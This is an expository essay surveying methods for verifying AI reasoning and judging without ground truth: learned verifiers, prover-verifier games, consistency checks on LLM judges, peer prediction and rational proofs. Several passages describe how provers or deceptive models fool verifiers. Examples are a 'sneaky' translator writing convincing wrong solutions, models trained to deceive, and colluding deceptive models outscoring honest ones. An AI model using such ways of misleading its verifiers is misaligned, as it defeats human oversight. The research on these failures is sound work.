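A statement here is a problem together with a list of reasoning steps. Balcan and colleagues call the list a trace. Suppose the problem is to find y when √(y − 1) = 4. One trace is "y − 1 = 16, so y = 17". A verifier h reads the problem and the steps so far, and outputs yes if the latest step follows from what came before it. It accepts the trace if it outputs yes at every step. Otherwise, its first no marks the first faulty step. If a trace starts with "y − 1 = 8", a correct verifier must reject that step but may output anything for later steps.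 The verifier checks only whether each step is legitimate, so it may accept a trace that stops at "y − 1 = 16" and never gives y.

The learner begins with a set H of candidate verifiers, which might be the same language model with a million different prompts. Balcan and colleagues assume that one candidate, h\*, is perfect, but the learner doesn't know which.

Their easiest goal is a low error rate on random traces. The learner receives traces from some fixed source, with the first faulty step marked in each bad one, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the marks. Let ε be the error rate we will tolerate on new traces from the same source, and δ the chance we will tolerate of ending up with a worse candidate. A candidate with an error rate above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm).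 Since there are |H| candidates, the probability that any bad one survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if m is at least

(1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to 100 × (13.816 + 4.605), or about 1,842 labelled traces. A billion candidates would need only about 691 more.

The number of traces the formula gives grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it stays manageable for long lists, but not for training a large language model from scratch. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, for which the formula gives about 1.1 trillion traces. That many is always enough. Large models often do well with far fewer, but this proof doesn't cover those cases.

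A verifier that meets this goal may still be easy to fool. When it rejects a step, a language model can rewrite the step and try again until something passes. If each faulty attempt had only a 1% chance of passing, independently of the others, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts would pass. The 1% figure may not apply, because the rewritten traces no longer come from the same source as the training examples. Balcan and colleagues point out that the verifier's feedback may cause this change.

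### Guarantees that cover every trace

They therefore define a stricter goal. For most problems, the verifier should accept no faulty trace, whoever wrote it. To reach this, the learner needs a gold standard reasoner g, which is assumed to provide only correct traces for each training problem x.

Suppose first that each problem has only a few correct traces and g supplies them all. The learner can then generate its own negative examples, because any step that departs from all the correct traces is faulty. The earlier calculation still applies, with problems in place of traces. After about 1,842 problems, the learner can be 99% confident that, on at least 99% of new problems, its verifier accepts every trace in g(x) and nothing else.

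This guarantee holds against every prover but only for most problems, whereas ordinary soundness covers every false statement. A prover who can choose the problem may pick one from the 1% that the guarantee doesn't cover.

"Faulty" here also covers any valid solution missing from g(x), so the verifier must reject it. That may suit a puzzle solver that follows a fixed procedure, but people can word the same proof in many ways. The figure of 1,842 also leaves out the computing work. If a step can be any five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible steps, far too many to try as negative examples.

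When there are few possible steps and each problem has a single correct trace, a verifier that rejects every wrong step can be used to solve the problem. One can try each possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then do the same for each later step. Learning to verify in this strict sense is therefore about as hard as learning to solve.

If a problem has too many correct solutions to list, g can supply one at random, and the learner then sees only correct traces. Balcan and colleagues keep every candidate that accepts all the examples, and accept a new trace only if all of them accept it. This verifier never accepts a faulty trace for any problem, because h\* is always among the remaining candidates and would reject it. But it may reject correct traces, and the number of examples needed to limit this grows with |H| rather than its logarithm.

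The table compares the three goals for a million candidates, with 99% confidence in each case.

| What the learner receives | What the verifier then does | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Random traces with the first faulty step marked | Judges 99% of new traces from the same source correctly | 1,842 |
| Problems with all their correct solutions | On 99% of new problems, accepts every correct solution and no faulty trace | 1,842 |
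| Problems with one random correct solution each | Never accepts a faulty trace and, on 99% of new problems, accepts at least 90% of correct solutions | 693 million |

To see why the last number is so large, suppose that solutions come in a million kinds and exactly one kind is faulty. Candidate 1 rejects only the first kind, candidate 2 only the second, and so on. A correct solution of the fifth kind rules out only candidate 5, so the learner needs examples of a large share of the kinds before it can safely accept most solutions. With 250,000 examples, whatever algorithm the learner uses, a verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions has at least a one in three chance of also accepting the faulty kind.

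Some sets of candidates have more structure, so a verifier can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms, and valid proofs use only those in some unknown subset. There are 2²⁰ possible subsets, again about a million candidates. But the learner can accept a proof if each of its axioms has appeared in a correct example. The number of examples it needs then grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of subsets.

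### The perfect verifier brings back the set of true statements

In all three goals, the perfect verifier h\* determines which traces are faulty. The set of true statements is therefore

L = {(x, τ) : h\* outputs yes at every step of the trace τ}.

When the learner has a gold standard reasoner, L is also the set of problems paired with the full solutions in g(x). L is independent of the verifier that the learner produces, as soundness requires. Learning from examples thus removes the need to write L down, but L must still be determinate, because otherwise there is no perfect h\* for the proofs to refer to.

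The method that keeps all the remaining candidates gives a sound verifier even before the learner has seen any examples, when all million candidates remain. The verifier accepts a trace only if every remaining candidate accepts it, and h\* is assumed to be one of them, so h\* accepts it too. Soundness therefore comes entirely from the assumption that h\* is among the candidates, and the examples only improve completeness.

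If h\* is not among the candidates, they may all make the same mistake, such as accepting a false claim about a rare disease. Additional correct solutions would never reveal this mistake, because a correct solution can rule out a candidate that is too strict but not one that is too lenient.

Balcan and colleagues also analyze the other two goals when no candidate is perfect. The learner picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the examples, and that candidate's error rate is at most ε above the best candidate's. Their proof shows that about 382,000 examples suffice for a million candidates and the same ε and δ. If the best candidate errs on 8% of cases, the learned verifier may err on 9%. Under the stricter goal, an error is a problem on which the verifier accepts some faulty trace or rejects a correct one. On some of those problems, a prover who finds a faulty trace that the verifier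 accepts may succeed every time.

Disagreement among experts can also rule out a perfect candidate, because no fixed verifier can agree with two graders who label the same proof differently. Pairs of graders in *IMProofBench* agreed only 66.7% of the time on whether an answer contained incorrect logic. Suppose the labels come from randomly chosen graders who agree at that rate. The best a verifier can do is side with the majority on each answer, so it can match a new grader's label no more than about 83% of the time, however many examples it has.

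Even if there is no fact about which grader is right, the verifier's average rate of agreement with graders still has a clear meaning, but the claim that it accepts no faulty answer does not. One could take all the helpfulness labels from a single teacher, but the verifier would then learn only her standard, and only if she applied it consistently.

### How many bad proofs may it accept while learning?

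In *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), traces arrive one at a time rather than from a fixed source, and each may depend on how the verifier responded to earlier ones. After each verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step, if there is one. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it misses the first fault or places it too late, and a completeness mistake if it places the fault too early.

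Accepting a wrong step is often worse than rejecting a right one, because the rest of the argument builds on the wrong step, whereas the language model can usually try again after a rejection. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and a solution takes 20 steps. On its own, the model succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier lets it try each step up to ten times, it succeeds about 98% of the time. Wrong rejections would use up some of those tries, but a single wrong acceptance would spoil the solution.

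A learner that treats soundness and completeness mistakes alike can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Roughly, each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the number of mistakes grows only with log|H|. But a learner that must never make a soundness mistake can make up to |H| − 1 completeness mistakes. In the example with a million kinds of solution, it has to reject each kind until the expert confirms that the kind is valid, so it can make 999,999 mistakes.

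If the learner may make one soundness mistake, it can accept every kind until the expert objects, which reveals the faulty kind. It then makes only one mistake in total. Some sets of candidates lead to more mistakes, but *Verify to Amplify* gives a formula for an upper limit on the total for any set. For a million candidates, the limit falls from 999,999 mistakes to 1,413 if the learner may make one soundness mistake, and to 181 if it may make two. If it may make 18 or more, the limit is 19.

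These limits hold even if a dishonest prover chooses every trace, so they are a much stronger guarantee than a low error rate on random traces. Whether even one soundness mistake is acceptable depends on what the verifier approves. An expert can correct a bad line of algebra, but may not be able to undo the harm from a plan that puts lead into a town's drinking water.

The theorems again assume that H contains a perfect candidate, which here means one that always agrees with the expert. As with the human-judgement oracle, accepting a bad plan doesn't count as a mistake if the expert approves it.

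### What experiments have measured

Some researchers train the prover as well as the verifier. In 2021, Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which one neural network learns to judge claims while another learns to convince it. The prover sends a single message, and the verifier then decides. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics.

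In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) extend these games to longer conversations and several provers. They define soundness as Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff did, relative to a fixed set of true cases. They prove that a solution of their main game is exactly a valid proof system, provided that the verifier minimises its error on the worst possible input and the prover responds as well as possible to whatever verifier it faces. They also show that this correspondence can fail in the one-message game.

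In practice, training meets neither condition. It usually minimises the average error on labelled examples, and the prover is only as good as its training. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore warn against treating the method, in its current form, as a guarantee of safety.

One of the two experiments used 10,000 small random graphs to test whether verifiers could learn to judge if two graphs are isomorphic. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other, so the correct labels follow from a mathematical definition. With a prover's help, the verifiers in the main protocol learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, including some verifiers that were too weak to do so alone.

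In the other experiment, the task was to decide whether a Python program does what its English description requires. People wrote the correct programs. To make incorrect ones, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini insert a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters, and checked that the program then failed at least one test. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier.

The best protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of this advantage may come from the training method, because a different method made the lone verifier much more accurate. To approximate the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each example ten times and counted those on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols did significantly better than the lone verifier here too. But every run used a prover from the same training, and a prover better at misleading the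 verifier might have exposed more failures.

Training a model to write solutions that a verifier can check may make its answers worse. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model Kirchner and colleagues trained this way got 60% of its answers right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee split the work between two models, a solver that finds the answer and a translator that rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. During training, a "sneaky" version of the translator tries to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

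On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the translator. A model trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game scored 22.3%, though Kim and Lee suggest it may also have done worse because it lacked room to reason before writing the proof. They didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

None of these percentages is a soundness error. The main evidence about soundness is that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round before it could convince the verifier. Kim and Lee also define a correct solution as one whose final answer matches the answer key, so a solution with two errors that cancel out belongs to L. A verifier could satisfy their definition by solving the problem itself and ignoring the reasoning.

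### Accepting answers without training

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses existing language models without further training. In its method, prover-verifier deliberation, the prover gives an answer supported by three to five smaller claims. The verifier challenges the claim it finds most doubtful, and eventually accepts or rejects the argument. The system reports an answer with high confidence if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

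The tests used two sets of questions with answer keys. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the other set was 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many expert subjects. The table gives the accuracy of the high-confidence answers. The other two columns, calculated from the published percentages, give the shares of right and wrong final answers that were high-confidence.

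| Prover and verifier | Questions | High-confidence answers that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 84.2% | 52% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 97.6% | 5% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 59.0% | 39% | 68% |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 15.2% | 33% | 23% |

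Of the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted, 84.2% were right, mainly because most of Sonnet's answers were right. Haiku still accepted 24 of Sonnet's 46 wrong answers. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted a smaller share of the wrong answers, yet only 15.2% of the answers it accepted were right. The accuracy of accepted answers therefore depends heavily on the prover, whereas soundness is supposed to protect us even when the prover is bad.

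Sedoc and colleagues tried a simpler method on the same GPQA questions. They asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept the answer only if all eight agreed. This covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Deliberation with Haiku covered slightly more questions, 77%, and used about three model calls per question instead of eight.

Sedoc and colleagues don't claim formal soundness, and they assume an honest prover that defends its best answer. A determined writer can often get a model judge to accept a wrong answer, so these results may not hold for a prover that tries to deceive. The researchers also suggest that users who don't know the right answers can tell when the method has stopped working, because accepted answers are then no more accurate than the rest. But users would need the right answers to measure the accuracy of either group.

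Every property tested in these experiments had labels, which came from the mathematics of graphs, from working programs and software tests, or from answer keys. Replacing them with a person's opinion would be especially hard in a game like Kim and Lee's, where the sneaky translator writes new solutions throughout training and a program checks each final answer against the key. If the prover wrote essays instead, someone would have to decide whether each new essay was unhelpful. If that person made systematic mistakes, the training would reward the verifier for repeating them.

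### Verifiers that people write by hand

Another approach trains only the prover and leaves the verifier fixed. In 2024, Amit and colleagues introduced self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove to a hand-written verifier that this answer is correct. Since training doesn't change the verifier, a badly trained model can make the system less complete but not less sound.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed verifiers to test how well AI agents can prove things. Its benchmark has 100 tasks from 15 problem families. In six of the families, the agent and the verifier exchange several rounds of messages, and the soundness error is below 2⁻²³, or about 1 in 8.4 million.

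In one family, the agent must prove that two graphs are not isomorphic. The protocol works like the one for quadratic nonresidues. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, renames its points at random and asks the agent which graph it started from. If the graphs are isomorphic, the agent can only guess, so over 24 independent rounds a false claim passes with probability at most 2⁻²⁴.

Hammond and Adam-Day trained verifiers that also learned to compare graphs very accurately, but they measured that accuracy on test graphs with a particular prover. The limit of 2⁻²⁴ holds for every pair of isomorphic graphs and every possible prover. Shu and colleagues can prove this limit because the definition of isomorphic graphs determines exactly what happens when the agent's claim is false.

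All the statements in the benchmark are true, so the scores measure how well the agents can prove them and don't test soundness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 24 of the 40 multi-round tasks, while Kimi K3 completed three. Some failures had little to do with mathematics. GPT-5.6 Terra made practical errors, such as mishandling the protocol or its tools, in 45% of its multi-round runs, compared with 17.5% for Sol. A weaker agent proves fewer true statements, but its chance of proving a false one has the same upper limit.

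## What can be guaranteed without a set of true statements?

Some guarantees rely on facts that hold whatever L turns out to be. For example, if a judge accepts both "this essay is helpful" and "this essay is not helpful", we know without reading the essay that it has made a mistake. Other guarantees replace L with something easier to observe, such as what raters report.

### Catching a judge in a contradiction

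Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define a consistency check by two conditions, P and Q. P relates statements to each other, for example "x₂ is the negation of x₁". Q relates verdicts to each other, for example "the judge accepts at most one of the two". Whenever P holds for some statements, Q must hold for the correct verdicts on them, whatever those are. A judge f passes the check if, for all statements,

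P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

One violation proves that at least one verdict is wrong, but doesn't show which. Fluri and his co-authors call a check sound if every violation it finds is a real mistake, so "sound" here describes the test, not the judge. If the judge is randomised, a single case of accepting both a claim and its negation could fall within the allowed error s. But if one prover can get a claim accepted with probability above s, and another can do the same for its negation, the accepted set A(V) contains both. The judge is then unsound for every L that doesn't contain both.

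Fluri and colleagues assume that each statement has a correct answer, but the negation check also works for some vague statements. Accepting both a claim and its negation is wrong on every sharpening, just as it is wrong to accept both that Ana's essay is the best and that Ben's is. On a theory of degrees, however, a claim and its negation might both be half true, and a judge that accepts anything true to degree 0.5 would be right to accept both.

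Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing it. Suppose a judge considers 1,000 claims and their negations, and accepts both statements in 80 pairs and exactly one in each of the other 920. One acceptance in each of the 80 pairs must be wrong, and the 920 single acceptances might all be right or all be wrong, so the judge has made between 80 and 1,000 wrong acceptances. If it had accepted exactly one statement in every pair, it would have passed the check, but the number of wrong acceptances could still be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. A judge that reversed every verdict of a perfect judge would pass while accepting only false statements.

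Even with more checks, consistency can justify rejecting a judge but never accepting one. Comparisons should be transitive, for example, so a judge that prefers essay A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A judge that always prefers the longer essay passes this check. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten essays without ties, and all of them are transitive, but at most one is right.

### How consistent are language models?

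In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to forecast events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. The table shows how often strong violations occurred.

| Check | What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
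| Monotonicity | Forecasts of a sporting record never get worse over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The team then told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite. Strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but paraphrasing violations rose to 17.3% and violations of Bayes' rule to 68.6%. The two increases are about five extra violations each, so they could be chance. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that improving a model on one check makes it more consistent in general. If developers train a model to pass a particular check, passing it is weaker evidence about the model's other judgements.

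Another experiment concerned bail, where people often disagree about the right decision. GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse. We can tell that something is wrong with these decisions without knowing which suspects deserve bail.

Random testing can miss most violations. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, rates positions from −1 to 1. When researchers rotated or mirrored random positions in ways that don't affect the game, its ratings differed by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of cases. When they searched for positions that would produce such differences, the rate was 0.2% to 0.5%. A low violation rate on random statements is therefore weak evidence about the statements a dishonest prover would choose.

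Contradictions also occur in simpler questions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) suggests that such contradictions can arise late in a model's computation. The study fitted a readout that predicts a model's yes-or-no verdict from its internal activity, and this readout kept tracking the original verdict even when the model contradicted itself on the negated question. However, the readout learned from the model's own verdicts, so it can be stable and still be wrong.

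In practice, consistent judges may still tend to be better judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scored language models on the stability and transitivity of their preferences, without any human labels. The scores correlated highly with results on two labelled benchmarks. This is a good reason to use consistency when choosing among existing judges. However, establishing the correlation required labels, and the correlation might disappear if developers trained judges to be consistent.

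Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a judge that gives every essay three out of five would repeat its scores 100% of the time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that two language models repeated their own scores exactly 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, and it measures their agreement with human raters separately.

Aggregate figures can also hide contradictions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that judges' preferences were far less transitive on individual documents than the overall statistics suggested. Reliability depended more on the criterion than on the judge. All four models could judge coherence and relevance reliably, but the study advises scepticism about any model's verdicts on fluency.

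For a vague property, a violation of transitivity isn't always clearly a mistake. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that most violations involved ties. For example, a judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. If the judge were comparing the number of words in essays, this would be a mistake. But in the series of shortened explanations of the tides, each version seems as helpful as the next, while the full text is clearly more helpful than the blank page. If "equally helpful" means "not noticeably different", even a judge that makes no mistakes will violate transitivity. The correct verdicts don't satisfy Q, so violating Q doesn't prove that a judge has erred.

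### Paying raters to be honest

Peer prediction concerns whether raters report what they think, not whether they are right. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed the method for cases such as product reviews, where there may be no objective outcome to compare a rating with. Simply paying raters for agreeing with each other can reward lying.

An example that applies their numbers to essays shows why. Half of all essays are strong and half are weak. A rater gets a good impression from 85% of the strong essays and 45% of the weak ones. Maya and Tom read the same essay separately, and Maya's impression is poor. The essay is probably weak, but there is still a 54% chance that Tom's impression is good. If Maya earns money only when they agree, she should report "good". If her impression had been good, the chance that Tom's was good too would be 71%.

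Miller and his co-authors instead treat Maya's report as a forecast of Tom's. If she reports a and he reports b, her score is

ln g(b | a),

where g(b | a) is the probability that Tom has impression b if Maya has impression a. This gives four possible scores.

| Maya's report | Tom reports "good" | Tom reports "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| "Poor" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

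If Tom is honest and Maya's impression is poor, reporting "poor" gives her an expected score of 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78) = −0.69, while reporting "good" gives her −0.75. If her impression is good, honesty gives her −0.60 and lying −0.67. Honesty is better in both cases, and the same is true for Tom if Maya is honest. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The organisers can make the scores positive by adding the same amount to each.

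The organisers need to know all these probabilities, and the raters have to accept them. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids the need for these estimates by asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of raters call an essay unhelpful, but the average prediction (a geometric mean) was 25%. That answer scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% call it helpful, but the average prediction was 75%, so their answer scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The minority scores higher here, so people have no reason to side with the majority. Raters still need to have the same background beliefs, but the organisers don't need to know them.

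### Coordination, bribes and shared mistakes

The example has other equilibria besides honesty. If Tom always reports "good", Maya scores −0.34 by doing the same and −0.62 by reporting "poor", so she should always report "good" too. Both then ignore the essays and score −0.34 every time, which is higher than the −0.63 they average when honest. Always reporting "poor" is also an equilibrium, though they score lower than they would by being honest.

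With at least three raters, the organisers can subtract another rater's score from each rater's payment, so that the payments always add up to zero. The raters then can't all gain by colluding. But no rater can influence the amount subtracted from their own payment, so always reporting "good" is still an equilibrium, and raters can do it without reading anything. Miller and colleagues also suggest pairing raters at random after the reports are in, and bringing in an outside expert if the ratings look suspicious. The expert could expose lazy raters, but the organisers would then have to trust the expert's judgement.

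The incentive to be honest can also be small. When Maya has a poor impression, she loses only about 0.06 points by lying. If each point is worth £10, a bribe of £1 from the essay's author is enough to change her report. The organisers can raise the payments if they know how large a bribe to expect. Maya may also lie if she knows something about Tom's tastes that the organisers don't, because a false report might then predict his rating better.

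Even honest raters may share a mistake. The calculation doesn't depend on what "strong" and "weak" mean, as long as they explain why the raters' impressions tend to agree. Suppose a confident tone impresses raters, so that 85% of confident essays and 45% of hesitant ones make a good impression. The scores are exactly the same, and honest raters will reliably report which essays sound confident. Peer prediction at best reveals what raters think, so it can't correct the systematic errors that would make a human-judgement oracle a bad standard.

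### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after seeing another model's answer. If s is the model being scored and t is the other one, the score is

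ln Pr(answer of t | answer of s) − ln Pr(answer of t).

An answer thus scores well if it helps the expert predict the other answer. Subtracting the second term removes the reward for saying the same thing every time. If all the models did this and the expert knew it, the expert could predict their answers without help, and every score would be zero. Qiu's team proves that honesty is an equilibrium and scores at least as well as any other equilibrium, if all the models have the same prior beliefs. A second theorem allows different priors if the pool of models and experts is large and representative, but then honesty is only approximately an equilibrium.

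In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. According to the researchers, a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies heavily on the other model's answer, and a misleading answer therefore harms its predictions more.

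Larger experts were not always better. With an expert of half a billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With 7 billion parameters it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. A direct judge of that size reached 0.24. Anyone using the method therefore has to find a suitable expert, which Qiu and colleagues suggest doing on tasks with known answers.

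The theorems apply to one model deviating alone, so they don't cover collusion. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when one of the four was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Not covering collusion is a serious limitation if all the models are copies of one system, because they may all deceive in the same way.

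The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in the sciences. The researchers could tell where the scores were misleading because all these questions had answers that a program could check. This check would not be possible for helpfulness, which has no such answers.

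### Predictions that look like real ratings

We can predict whether a rater will call an essay helpful, instead of asking whether it is helpful. We can observe the rater's verdict even if nobody can say whether it is right. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines when such predictions are good.

Draw an essay i at random and let o\* be a real rater's verdict on it, 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "unhelpful". A predictor p gives each essay a probability p(i). We can use it to produce an artificial verdict o by tossing a coin that gives 1 with that probability. A test A looks at an essay and a verdict and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test A in the class,

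|Pr[A(i, o\*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, o) = 1]| ≤ ε.

No test in the class can then distinguish real verdicts from artificial ones with an advantage greater than ε. If raters disagree about an essay, p(i) can be the share who would approve it, so nobody has to settle the dispute.

Suppose half of the essays are short and half are long. Raters approve 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones, but the predictor gives every essay a 60% probability of approval. A test that outputs 1 whenever the verdict is positive does so 60% of the time with both real and artificial verdicts. A test that outputs 1 only when the verdict is positive and the essay is short does so 40% of the time with real verdicts and 30% of the time with artificial ones. If ε is 1%, the predictor fails because this difference of 10 percentage points is larger than ε.

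We repair the predictor by changing its predictions to 80% for short essays and 40% for long ones. Dwork and colleagues build predictors this way. They look for a test that can tell the difference, adjust the predictor, and repeat until no test in the class succeeds, which they prove takes a limited number of rounds. If the tests don't inspect the predictor's program or query it about other essays, the predictor only has to be roughly 1/ε² times as large as the tests, or 10,000 times for ε = 1%. This holds however complicated the raters' reasons are.

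The repaired predictor can still be wrong about every short essay. Suppose half of the short essays explain the tides correctly, and raters approve all of those and 60% of the others. If the tests consider only length, a prediction of 80% passes, although the true probability for each essay is 20 percentage points higher or lower. A test for correct explanations would reveal the error, but only if someone can write one. Dwork and colleagues emphasise that an incorrect model can pass every efficient test. For example, if raters approve exactly half of the essays for reasons that no efficient test can detect, predicting 50% for every essay passes.

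Even an unlimited class of tests would not protect against rare bad essays. Suppose the predictor is accurate except on the 0.5% of essays that contain a certain trick, which makes it certain of approval though raters always reject them. Because these essays are so rare, no test can have an advantage above 0.5%, and the predictor passes with ε = 1%. A dishonest writer can still use the trick in every essay. The definition allows this because it only averages over essays, whereas soundness applies to every false statement.

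The guarantee also depends on what information the tests can use. Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access. At the first level, a test uses only essays and verdicts. The second adds the predictions for those essays, the third adds predictions for other essays the test submits, and the fourth adds the predictor's code. The second level is closely related to multi-calibration, which roughly requires predictions to match approval rates within every group in a chosen collection. For example, if the predictor gives some essays in a group a 90% chance of approval, raters should approve about 90% of them. Tests at the third level are much more powerful, so Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of risk predictions, such as those used in courts, should have at least that level of access.

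A school could use such a predictor to accept only essays with a predicted approval of at least 90%. If the predictor is well calibrated and future essays resemble those used for training, raters would approve roughly 90% or more of the accepted essays. But if the raters favor essays that sound confident, the predictor will predict higher approval for those essays, and it will reproduce this mistake more closely as its predictions become more accurate.

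### A prover who wants to be paid

Rational proofs, which Azar and Micali introduced in 2012, also use payments but still need a defined correct answer. The prover tries to maximise its payment, which the verifier calculates from their conversation, rather than to deceive the verifier regardless of what it earns. According to *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023), the protocol computes a function f if, for every input x, any prover that maximises its expected payment leads the verifier to f(x).

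The contract has 10,000 sentences, of which people would call 9,399 clear. The prover reports the share of clear sentences, p. The verifier picks one sentence at random and asks a person whether it is clear. The payment follows Brier's rule, a classic way to score forecasts that *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) also uses. The prover receives −2(1 − p)² if the sentence is clear and −2p² if it isn't. If the true share is q, reporting p lowers the expected payment by 2(p − q)² compared with reporting q, so the prover does best to report exactly 0.9399. The verifier needs one human answer, compared with 300 in the protocol with spot checks.

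But the verifier can't tell whether the prover is lying, and relies entirely on the prover's wish to be paid. If the prover claims 95% so that the contract passes, it loses only 2 × 0.0101², or about 0.0002 points. At £1 a point, that is a fiftieth of a penny, which a contract's author would gladly give up to have the contract pass. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) therefore studies the utility gap, a lower limit on how much the prover loses by giving a wrong answer. This limit replaces separate conditions for soundness and completeness. To make the 95% lie cost £1, the verifier would need possible payments that differ by almost £10,000.

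Maya's score used the same idea, but the organisers compared her report with Tom's because they had no correct answer. In the contract example, people's answers define which sentences are clear, so the verifier can sample what the prover has to report. If the question is whether an essay is helpful, f(x) is undefined, and no payment can make a prover report it. The verifier could instead pay for an accurate forecast of a random rater's verdict, and the prover would then report how many raters approve of the essay.
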